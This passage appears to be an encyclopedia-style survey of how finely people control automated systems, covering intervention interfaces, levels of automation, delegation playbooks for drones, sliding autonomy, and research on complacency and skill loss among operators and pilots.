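# Granularity of human control in automated systems: relying on automation and taking over for limited periods

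## What it means to control an automated system finely or coarsely

In human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers, granularity of control refers to how many separate actions a person must take to get a wanted result from a system. The idea matters most for automated systems that run without human input most of the time but let a person briefly take detailed control when something unusual happens. Some cars work this way, as do robots with a remote operator, programs that reorder stock for a shop, and AI agents that click and type on somebody's computer. The person's share of the work goes from almost nothing to a great deal and back, and designers must decide how much a single command should cover at each point.

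Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, explain granularity of control with three ways of parking a car. A driver who parks by hand assesses the situation every 100 to 500 milliseconds and corrects the steering, the accelerator or the brake. At that rate, a thirty-second manoeuvre takes 60 to 300 rounds of looking and correcting. A driver with a parking assistant picks a spot and starts the procedure, and the car does the rest. With a fully autonomous car, the driver gets out and the car finds a spot by itself.

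They define granularity of control as the number of actions a user needs during the interaction to achieve the desired effect. They write that the autonomous car shows "even greater granularity", but many readers would take that to mean more detail, the opposite of what they mean. "Finer" and "coarser" are less likely to be misread. Control is finer when the person must perform many small actions and coarser when a few will do.

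The count also depends on what the person wants. A driver who gets out and lets the car park itself loses nothing if any spot will do, but if she wants the shaded spot near the entrance, she has lost the action that would have got it, unless the car lets her step in.

### The cycle of use and intervention

Schmidt and Herrmann describe the use of an automated system as a cycle that starts with configuration. Programmers write the code, installers and users choose settings, and in some systems a learning algorithm adjusts the behaviour, all based on a forecast of what regular use will require. Regular use, also called the reliance phase, comes next. The automation runs the task without detailed input from the person and keeps its feedback to a minimum. Occasionally, the person intervenes in response to an exception or a new opportunity. Control and feedback become fine-grained for a while,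 and then the automation resumes. If people keep making the same intervention, the system may need reconfiguration, a lasting change to the settings or rules that either the user or the system's adaptive software can make.

Even controlling a motion-sensor light can involve the whole cycle of configuring, intervening and reconfiguring. The user configures the light by setting the sensor's threshold and the timer, and intervenes by keeping it on longer one evening or turning it off early. A user who has to keep it on longer every evening would do better to change the timer.

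Schmidt and Herrmann define an intervention as something the user does while the system is running that diverts it from its predefined behaviour. It is unplanned, rare and quick to start, takes effect at once, and has to end. They point to truck drivers who switch off their automatic distance braking, forget to switch it back on, and regularly cause accidents on highways. A plain on/off switch leaves the braking off until the driver reverses it, even if she wanted it off for only a few minutes. The same confusion can arise when a commuter redirects an autonomous car. She may want a detour for today, or she may have a new workplace, and the interface has to make clear which of these changes she is making.

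Schmidt and Herrmann, using airline pilots as their example, give two reasons not to have a person watch an automated system all the time, ready to act. The first is that people are bad at monitoring a system that works by itself for hours and then reacting in a moment of crisis. The second is that the user has no reason to stay involved while the system is doing what she expects.

They also reject the fully hands-off alternative, because no developer can foresee every need. Their example is a first drive from the San Francisco Bay Area to a campground in Yosemite. Although the trip is new to the traveller, the car's software may be able to draw on a thousand similar trips by other people. She needs to pay attention only where her requirements differ from the majority's, because the system has no record of those differences. Letting her intervene also makes the system cheaper to build, since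 developers can put less effort into rare exceptions.

Schmidt and Herrmann support their argument with examples rather than measurements, and they leave open the hard problem of how a person who has stopped watching will know when to step in. They want interfaces that keep her aware of the automation without demanding her attention, but admit that these two aims conflict. A system also cannot reliably alert her to needs its designers did not anticipate, and Schmidt and Herrmann say that such needs cause most interventions.

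### Supervisory, shared and traded control

Engineers have an older term, supervisory control, for arrangements in which a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs the continuous loop of sensing and acting. The idea developed around machines that were hard to steer by hand from a distance.

An experimental manipulator arm at MIT, intended for undersea work, shows how much a single command could do even in the late 1970s. The operator recorded a string of steps for taking a nut off a bolt: grip, turn by 180 degrees, pull, and check the resisting force to find out whether the nut had come free. If it had not, the program repeated the turn. A second string put the nut in a box. The operator could store both strings under one button, then remove and box each further nut with a single press. The operator could also return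 the arm to manual control immediately by pulling on the control stick during the run.

That pull on the stick is a case of traded control, in which person and machine do the same task at different times. In shared control, they work on it at the same time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) compares the two in a driving experiment. In the traded mode, full authority over the car shifts between driver and automation depending on whether the driver is applying torque to the steering wheel. In the shared mode, called haptic shared control, both exert force on the wheel, and the driver feels what the automation is doing. The experiment tests how far each mode gives drivers "meaningful human control", which requires that the system's behaviour follow the reasons of the people concerned and that responsibility for that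 behaviour be traceable to at least one human.

Whether control is shared or traded determines what a person's movements mean. Schmidt and Herrmann ask what an autonomous car should do when someone presses the accelerator and then lets go. If control is shared, letting go might be a request to slow down. If the driver had taken over, the same movement might mean that she is finished and wants the automatic speed control back. The field uses these terms more loosely than their definitions suggest. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that combine people, software and machines, applies "shared control" to an arrangement in which the automation must also recognise when to step in and when to defer to the operator, which comes close to trading.

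### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known vocabulary in the field is a ladder. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels between full human control and full automation. In the version that most later writers use, the levels run as follows:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
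4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person if she asks.
9. It acts, and informs her only if its own program selects the event for reporting.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The levels on the list differ in more than the granularity of control. Going from level 5 to level 6 removes one human action per decision, because the system now proceeds unless the person objects. From level 7 to level 9, the person's part in the decision stays the same, and only what she knows about it changes.

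Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. One hospital system could diagnose a patient automatically and leave the choice of treatment entirely to the doctor, while another could leave the diagnosis to her and run the infusion pump by itself. Neither is plainly more automated than the other, and a single number for the whole system would hide which stages the doctor controls, which is what matters to her.

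### Objections to a single ladder

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to placing human control and computer automation at opposite ends of a single line, because this implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, instead uses separate axes for human control and automation, so that a system can score high on both. Surgical robots, for example, use elaborate machinery that lets surgeons make more precise incisions in organs that are hard to reach. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because nobody could react in time. Playing the piano is high in human control and low in automation, and people want it that way. Clocks and mousetraps are low in both.

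Failures occur at the edges of this plane, where either automation or human control is excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Boeing left the software out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. One such interlock on jet aircraft keeps the reverse thrusters from engaging until a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the aircraft is on the ground. The scheme remains in use, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, restates it with the same two dangers.

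Shneiderman shows that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control, though he concedes that it does when there is no time for a person to act, as with an airbag. His two axes, human control and automation, have no units of measurement, and counting a person's actions would not provide one for control. Someone who gives two commands an hour may have a great deal of control if those commands settle what matters to her and take effect at once, while someone who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day may have very little.

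Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues make a different objection, that levels hide how person and machine depend on each other. A level records who does a job, but not whether the person can see what the machine is about to do or whether the machine needs something from her partway through. In their alternative, "co-active design", designers analyze those dependencies before deciding what to automate. Shneiderman, who also criticizes levels, rejects the idea of computers as teammates or "co-active partners" and names Johnson's work as an example of it.

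The strongest evidence against the ladder comes from airlines. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on how airlines wrote their rules for pilots. Several airlines began with rigid, explicitly defined levels but concluded from experience that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently and in many combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

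### The defence of levels

David Kaber, an industrial engineer who helped develop later versions of the ladder, has responded to its critics. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he says levels are "handy" and the best thing researchers can offer designers until somebody produces a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning find this a weak reason for keeping a model that predicts badly.

The main dispute about levels of automation is how badly they predict the effects of automating a task. Defenders of levels often combine them with the four stages into a single "degree of automation". They expect a higher degree to improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but to make performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that bigger trees fall harder. Their main support is a 2014 analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and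 colleagues. Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 used anyone other than students, and that one of those four, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on any of its measures. In their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, more automation changed neither routine performance nor workload. It also improved the operators' situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening, what it meant and what was likely to come next), which the defenders' model predicts will decline.

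After a further critique in 2019, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that a missing effect of this kind does not properly test their claim. Their objection is reasonable, because the effect is mainly about what happens when automation fails, and Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier table of results has no figure for how the nuclear operators coped with a return to manual work. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion about complex workplaces. The prediction therefore remains unproven for control rooms and cockpits, but it has not been refuted.

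Levels still have a more modest use in comparing designs. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, recommends an established scale, such as the one he and Mica Endsley published in 1999, for the concept phase, when a team is working out which divisions of labour are feasible. For later phases, he recommends other methods, such as co-active design, alongside a more detailed version of the levels. Endsley likewise holds that levels are useful but belong inside a broader model, and Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying parts of the degree-of-automation model and elaborating others can address some of the doubts about its value in design.

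*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* compares levels of automation by treating each as a variant of one design, defined by the set of actions available to the automation. The three ways of parking fit this description well. When the driver parks by hand, the automation has no actions available. The parking assistant can steer and drive, and the autonomous car can also choose the spot. Each addition to the automation's list removes something from the driver's, so a designer can use the two lists to see exactly which decisions the driver would have to take back by intervening.

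## Ways to make a human command larger or smaller

In delegation, a supervisor hands over a task along with some authority to decide how to do it. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a traveller who can tell an assistant only to get her to Los Angeles on Monday, or can also specify the booking website, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, co-author of the four-stage scheme of automation, developed delegation as a way of controlling machines so that one person could give the same machine a large command at one moment and a string of small ones at the next.

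### A shared tree of tasks

Delegation fails if the two parties define a task differently. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, therefore start from a tree of tasks that the operator and the planning software share. In their combat drone example, a ground attack must include a flight in, an attack and a flight out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences, for which the tree lists three alternative methods. The operator can give an order at any level of the tree, and the software works out the levels below.

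The Playbook system is named after a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. A play is a ready-made plan with a short name. By calling one, a quarterback directs the whole team without telling each player where to run, and he can still add an instruction for one or two of them.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five kinds of order that such a system could accept:

- **A goal**, such as the destruction of an airfield. The machine may use any means available.
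- **A plan**, such as the play "Airfield Denial". The machine must follow it whatever the outcome.
- **A prohibition**, such as a valley that the aircraft must not fly through.
- **A requirement**, such as a rendezvous point that the plan must include.
- **A policy**, which ranks outcomes from better to worse for situations that nobody can foresee in detail.

A machine has to report when it cannot carry out one of the first four. The drone prototypes that Miller describes accepted only plans and requirements. He tried out policies in a separate system that divided a battlefield network's communications capacity according to a commander's priorities.

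### One drone mission at three depths

The number of commands grows as the operator moves down the tree. In a mission that Miller calls "Overfly target", a drone has to fly close enough to a target to record images of it. At the top of the tree, the operator gives one command, "Overfly", and the software plans the rest. One level down, she gives four: get airborne, fly to the target, photograph it, and "destage", the closing step. At the third level, she replaces the command to fly to the target with a separate command for each waypoint on the route. If the route has six waypoints, the mission takes nine commands, six for the waypoints and three for the other steps. These are minimum figures, since a command may also need details such as the aircraft or the altitude.

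Direct control with a joystick is finer-grained than setting waypoints, and counting commands makes little sense at this level. Miller and colleagues wrote in 2002 that each military drone then flying in Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people, all fully occupied with control at about this level.

Their own prototype, built on earlier work at Honeywell, went to the other extreme. The operator picks "Airfield Denial" and then a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Those five selections are enough for the software to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. She can also choose whether the aircraft fly in together or dispersed, or limit their altitude on take-off, and press "Finish Plan" whenever she wants the software to do the rest. If her instructions can't be combined, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board, the software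 reports the problem.

Commands can be too small to be useful. Miller and colleagues imagine a commander who plans a flap setting of 3.17 degrees for a precise fraction of a second in the afternoon. Nobody can know that far ahead which setting the aircraft will need, so the plan would be out of date before take-off. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish the smallest task a person would want to command, such as reaching a certain speed, from smaller tasks that only the software needs to handle. A command can also be too large. Telling pilots or planning software to "fly a mission" gives them too little information to act on.

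The size of a task is also separate from the machine's authority over it. In Miller's scheme, the operator could require her approval before takeoff, let the software fly to the target on its own, have it only recommend how to take the photograph, and require a report on the last step. She can limit resources in the same way, letting the software use her own unit's drone freely but requiring permission to borrow one from the battalion. Each approval adds an action, so an operator who gives the single command "Overfly" but insists on approving all four steps performs five actions, one more than if she had ordered the steps herself.

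### Herrmann's six levels of intervention

Playbook began as a tool for planning missions before take-off. Thomas Herrmann, who with Albrecht Schmidt introduced intervention interfaces, focuses on processes that are already running. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) sorts interventions into six levels. The examples in this table come from continuous control, such as driving a car or running the systems in a house.

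| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the automation | A driver stops automatic parking until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over in detail | A driver steers past a construction site herself |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a threshold or a rule | A driver lowers the car's speed for a scenic stretch of road |
| 4 | Changes a setting to find out what happens | A householder raises the threshold for a heating alarm to see whether the system can do without the warning |
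| 5 | Changes a setting for a future period | A householder cuts back the watering system for several days |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes | A householder delays several energy-hungry processes until the sun is out again |

Herrmann orders the levels by mental effort, which he says depends mainly on planning. Someone who pauses a machine only has to plan when it should resume. Steering past a construction site can rely on habit, but changing a threshold requires predicting its effect. Exploration also requires watching the result and adjusting the plan. A change that takes effect next week gives no immediate feedback, and linked processes can have side effects on each other.

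Herrmann illustrates exploration with a plant operator who receives an automatic warning that a pump is about to fail. If a spare pump is ready, she might ignore the warning to see whether the pump fails. She might also raise the limit for acceptable pressure fluctuations and check whether the system would still have given earlier warnings that proved correct. Either way, she learns how far to trust the system, which she would not learn by simply overriding it.

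Herrmann used a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions to derive the order, but did not test it in experiments. Some of the placements are debatable. He puts the short command "slow down" at level 2 and a lower speed through pretty countryside at level 3, but a driver might not notice the difference. Planning is also only one kind of effort. A driver who has not looked at the road for half an hour may find it much harder to steer past a construction site than to set a lower speed, although steering is at the lower level.

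The levels also don't measure granularity. Detailed takeover can involve hundreds of small corrections, far more than anything else in the table, but it ranks second from the bottom because those corrections need little planning. Changing a rule for next week may take a single action but much more planning. A designer who wants to make interventions easier therefore has to consider both the number of actions and the planning they require.

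Testing the scheme will be difficult. Herrmann knows of no complete intervention interface, only single features such as the party mode on a heating system or a coffee machine knob that changes the amount of water for one cup. Laboratory studies are also hard to set up, because people intervene in response to rare problems that researchers can't anticipate or reproduce systematically.

### Changing only what the machine senses, decides or does

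A person who intervenes can take over all of the machine's work or only part of it. Herrmann describes a driver whose car is parking itself and is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. She could take over and park by hand. She could change only what the car senses, by standing between it and the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle. She could change only the decision, by telling the car to keep a greater distance from obstacles when it reverses direction during this manoeuvre. Or she could take over only the action of changing direction, by pressing a button each time the car should do so.

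Of these options, setting a greater distance takes one command, while the driver must press the button for every change of direction. Standing in front of a moving car is a poor way to command it. Herrmann suggests that the car should at least remember the obstacle so that the driver can walk away.

To choose well, she has to know what is causing the problem. If the camera under the car is dirty, a new distance setting may not help, because the software has no usable image of the ground. If the camera works but the software does not treat soil as something to avoid, cleaning the lens won't help. Herrmann therefore wants systems to explain whether a problem comes from the sensors, the interpretation of their data, or the equipment that carries out the decision.

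Designers can also build this separation into a system from the start. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different level of automation for each stage of a decision in a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. The software filters the sensor data and suggests what they mean, but the operator can view the unfiltered data. The software also ranks the possible actions, and she can add one of her own. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, such as keeping the boats out of each other's way, but waits for her before taking actions that affect safety.

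The evidence for this design is limited to the opinions of four experts. Two naval experts compared two interfaces, each with one level of automation throughout, and had no clear favourite across situations. Two other experts then evaluated the mixed version, and their preferred level again depended on the stage and the context. These opinions support developing the design further, but cannot show that operators would perform better with it.

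### Planning a search by hand, by pattern or by constraint

In *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*, Lin and Goodrich (2015) compared commands of different sizes for planning the same drone flight. They asked 26 college students to plan 60-minute flights in search of a missing person. A map showed where the person was most likely to be, and a plan scored higher the more of that probability its path covered. Each student used three planning methods in two scenarios, with up to five minutes for each exercise. The harder scenario was based on a real case, in which an elderly couple was reported missing near a state park in Virginia, and included a second map showing where vegetation made people hard to spot.

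With the manual method, students flew a simulated drone with the arrow keys, sped up so that an hour of flight took two minutes. With the pattern method, they joined spirals, straight lines and back-and-forth sweeps, placing each shape with a click.

The third method, which Lin and Goodrich call sliding autonomy, used a path-planning algorithm. Students could set an endpoint on the map and drag a slider to choose how many minutes of flight the algorithm should plan. The suggested path changed as they moved the slider, and they approved it one stretch at a time. The algorithm had more freedom when the stretch was longer and less when the endpoint was distant, because the drone had to spend part of its time getting there. A student could let the algorithm plan the whole hour at once or split the hour into many short stretches.

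During each exercise, the students also had to answer four simple questions per minute in a chat window, to test how much attention the planning left them. The scores below are percentages of the best result any student achieved in the same scenario, averaged over both scenarios. The students rated their own workload on a 100-point scale.

| Method | Score | Workload | Chat questions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
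| Manual | 59.4% | 61.5 | 52.9% |
| Patterns | 72.8% | 49.2 | 56.7% |
| Sliding autonomy | 94.6% | 48.9 | 55.0% |

Sliding autonomy produced much better paths than the patterns did, with about the same workload. The differences in missed chat questions were not statistically significant.

Working alone, the algorithm scored 96.1% in the easier scenario and 78.3% in the harder one. With sliding autonomy, 23 of the 26 students also beat it in the easier scenario, and 24 did in the harder one. The harder search left more room for improvement, and students could weigh the two maps against each other there.

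The algorithm needed very little human input, however. Lin and Goodrich calculated that with a single endpoint it scored 99.5% in the easier scenario and 98.6% in the harder one, counting the best of three tries. Only two students beat the first figure and four the second. Yet about 89% of participants gave more than one input, many apparently for no gain, and fewer than half said they had tried letting the algorithm plan the whole flight.

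The study does not isolate the effect of command size. Only sliding autonomy used an algorithm to search for a good path, whereas a spiral covers the same shape of ground wherever the missing person is likely to be, so some of the gain must come from the algorithm. Lin and Goodrich also compared the students with a slower, more thorough algorithm that had no human help. It did slightly worse than the students in the easier scenario but beat their average by about five percentage points in the harder one, and they concede that better planning may matter more than interactive planning. The students also planned flights in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how well people redirect a drone already in the air.

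Sliding autonomy performed best, and 65% of the students thought it did, but about 69% preferred the patterns. Some were surprised when they set an endpoint in one area and the algorithm spent most of the flight in another, which scored higher but looked wrong. Planning could then turn into what Lin and Goodrich call "a fight between the human and autonomy". Many students wanted to make the path pass through intermediate points, which they could already do by setting several endpoints in a row. The researchers think the lack of an undo button, which the pattern method had, also counted against sliding autonomy.

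### What extra command sizes cost

The students who missed the intermediate points did not recognize that a useful command was available. People have to learn each additional size of command, and choosing between sizes takes time. Researchers have studied these demands with RoboFlag, a simulated game in which a person directs a team of robots to capture an opponent's flag.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, ran three experiments with this game. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, waypoints or both. Flexibility helped, but its benefit depends on how much else the person has to do. Furukawa, in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, reports an experiment with eight versions of the interface. Some versions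 fixed the size of a command, such as one waypoint for one robot or one group play for the whole team. Others let the player choose the kind of command, the number of robots it applied to, or both. Players did better with the flexible versions when they had four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight, although Furukawa writes in the abstract only that it was "somewhat reduced".

Large commands did reduce the workload, as players reported less mental work with plays than with only waypoints. Furukawa attributes the lost advantage to the work of choosing. A player with full flexibility has to pick a kind of command and then a number of robots before giving the order, and has less time to do this with eight robots. To test this, Furukawa simulated players' mental workload a thousand times for each interface and team size. Full flexibility produced a high workload, particularly with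 eight robots, much as the real players had reported. But the model already assumed that people decide more slowly when they have more options, so the simulation shows that the explanation fits the data but doesn't rule out others.

Large commands are also easier to misread because they leave much unsaid. Miller and colleagues point out that a pilot who tells a drone to "reconnoiter" an area saves time but gives up control over its route and speed. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, adds that people fill these gaps with shared assumptions; a football captain, for example, does not have to tell his team not to shoot the opposing players. Software has few of these assumptions, and the supervisor may be wrong about which ones it has. Miller wants the software to warn the supervisor before starting a play that would bring the fuel down to the level at which the aircraft must turn back.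 Even so, he writes, delegation "is not a panacea", since gaps in an order can still produce results the supervisor did not expect.

Offering several modes also creates a risk that people will forget which one is active. Van Tuijn and colleagues list this mode confusion among the drawbacks of their design for naval boats, and two passages in their paper illustrate how it might happen. In one, safety-critical actions wait for human approval. In the other, they can also go ahead when a visible countdown runs out. An operator who expected the first arrangement but was working with the second might stay silent to hold an action back, and the boat would carry it out when the countdown ended.

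The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US review of research on people working with AI, finds that playbooks reduce workload, even in situations that the plays do not fit well. It also warns about coarser control, which it calls "low" granularity. A person who lines up many tasks with a few large commands may have less situation awareness and may be less likely to notice that something unusual requires her to intervene. The review bases this warning on earlier research into automation and calls for studies of whether it holds for playbooks.

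## What long periods of reliance do to the person in charge

The concern that people lose familiarity with a machine they seldom have to control is older than playbooks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants where a computer keeps a process steady and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

### Bainbridge's ironies

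Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the jobs he can't. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks and no longer does the routine work that used to prepare her for them.

An operator who relies on automation for long periods loses manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible, while a beginner makes the output swing around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so someone who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again. When she takes over, she can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from her own last correction. She also needs more actions to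 get the same result, because she has to correct her corrections, and by then something has probably already gone wrong.

An operator's knowledge of the process fades during long periods of reliance on automation. People recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that they learn how a plant behaves only by trying things and seeing the results. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. In 1983 many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that the industry was relying on skills that later generations would not have.

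The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once on an alarm must decide without that time and with very little information. Bainbridge therefore divides the work between people and automation according to how quickly the plant needs a response. A person can work out what is happening if the plant can wait several minutes, but a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and a failure would have unacceptable consequences, the plant should not be built.

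Watching the automation doesn't solve the problem. Computers are often used because they can weigh more factors, and do it faster, than a person can, so the operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously."

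She drew these conclusions from scattered studies and industrial experience, and did not measure how quickly the losses set in. Later researchers measured this, mostly in simulated cockpits.

### Vigilance and complacency

Bainbridge cites laboratory research on vigilance from around 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. The usual remedy is an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Plants have also required operators to write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can do this without noticing what the numbers are.

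An experiment published by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in 1993 shows how quickly a person can start missing an automated system's errors. Participants in a simple flight simulator kept a marker on target and balanced the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines for malfunctions. The researchers had programmed the automation to miss some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

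*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, reports that participants detected over 75% of engine malfunctions when they watched the engines themselves. When they were backing up the automation, they detected about 32% of the malfunctions it missed, and the drop was apparent after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots did better than the non-pilots, but their detection rate also fell, from about 70% to about 55%.

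A person with three jobs may sensibly spend less time on the one that a machine is already doing, so a low detection rate does not by itself prove complacency. Better evidence is that participants missed far more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, which suggests that consistency led them to check less. The other jobs also mattered. When participants only had to monitor the engines, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

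Even an undistracted person may not be able to watch for as long as necessary. In a 40-minute simulated drive, people in a partly automated car had to look out for hazards that the automation might not handle. They detected fewer as the drive went on, and they found the watching stressful and hard work. However, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload with the automation on, while others found about the same level as in manual driving.

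### Endsley's automation conundrum

A person can be alert and still not understand what the machine is doing. Mica Endsley, who developed the standard account of situation awareness, attributes its loss to several causes. People who trust a system look at it less. The automation may also change the information they receive, sometimes by accident and sometimes because a designer deliberately removed some of it. And people who watch take in information more passively than people doing the task. When the system does something unexpected, they have to work out what it is doing and why before they can decide whether to step in.

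As automation improves, people have to take over less often, but each takeover becomes harder. Endsley (2018) describes this difficulty as the automation conundrum in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*. As designers automate more of a system and make the automation more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to have the critical information and to be able to take over when they have to.

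According to Endsley's figures for self-driving test cars in California, Mercedes-Benz's cars travelled an average of 4.5 miles in 2017 between disengagements, when the automation stopped driving, while Waymo's travelled 5,596 miles. At city speeds, the person in the Mercedes had to be ready to take over several times an hour, while the person in the Waymo car might have waited for weeks. Waymo's automation was far better at driving, but by Endsley's argument its test driver was more likely to be unprepared to take over.

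The conundrum describes a tendency that design may be able to reduce. Endsley and Esin Kiris reported in 1995 that intermediate levels of automation were most likely to preserve situation awareness and performance after a return to manual work. Endsley later advised that crews working with uncrewed vehicles use large, goal-level commands, along with displays that show what the automation is doing, how well it is working and what it will do next. On this view, a person can give few commands and still know enough to intervene, as long as the interface replaces the information she used to get from doing the work.

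### Eighteen experiments and a nuclear control room

The conundrum is closely related to the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps until the automation fails. The 2014 analysis behind that idea ranked the systems in each of its 18 experiments by their degree of automation. It then calculated how consistently each outcome rose or fell as automation increased, on a scale from −1 (always fell) to 1 (always rose).

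| Outcome | Average across experiments |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people resumed the task | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 |

All of these results were statistically significant at the usual threshold except the one for workload, which narrowly missed it. The values measure how regularly an outcome changed and are a poor guide to how large the change was. An average of −0.34 is also consistent with more automation having done no harm in some experiments. The losses seemed most likely when designers went from automating the analysis of information to automating the choice of action. A person who still makes the choice has a reason to look at the information behind it.

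In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern in a simulated nuclear plant, where a computerized system helped crews run test procedures on the pressure relief equipment. The crews worked manually and with three degrees of automation. At one point a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse and had better situation awareness on the researchers' measure.

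Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was in a plant valve, while the computerized procedures kept working throughout. Automation that helps people deal with faults should not be expected to make them worse at it while it is working. A test of the lumberjack effect would remove the procedures or make them recommend a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues also criticize the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

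They also argue that the study could not compare routine performance with performance when something went wrong, because it did not measure routine performance. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. They add that the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect, since operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance did not get worse.

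Even if the objection about the valve is right, the study is useful to plant designers, because both equipment and software fail, and in this case more automation did not leave crews less able to cope with failed equipment. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe similarly found that people in another complex control environment reported less workload with more automation, during disruptions as well as normal running, and that their performance varied least at the highest level of automation.

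Jamieson and Skraaning have a broader reason for doubting predictions from simple experiments. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour emerges from too many interactions for anyone to deduce it from laboratory averages. If they are right, designers would have to study each type of workplace directly. Researchers have rarely done this with experienced staff and automation that fails.

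### Which flying skills fade

Aviation has the best evidence on skill loss because researchers were studying how fast pilots forget long before cockpits were highly automated. In a 1971 study, pilots learned to fly on instruments and then stopped flying for four months. They could still scan the instruments and work the controls surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognizing abnormal situations.

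Airline pilots now face a different kind of inactivity, since they fly constantly but leave much of the work to the automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, 623 of them in the past year, and all had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying. Eleven still flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off but with the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, switched on. Only two ever practised with both off.

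The pilots flew similar routes with different amounts of automation, while an experimenter asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The table gives the share of assigned speeds and altitudes that they missed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet during arrival, and the share of their thoughts that were unrelated to the flight.

| How the pilots flew | Speeds missed | Altitudes missed | Unrelated thoughts |
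|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on | 8% | 2% | 20.0% |
| By hand, with flight director | 23% | 10% | 11.7% |
| By hand, without flight director | 15% | 10% | 6.9% |

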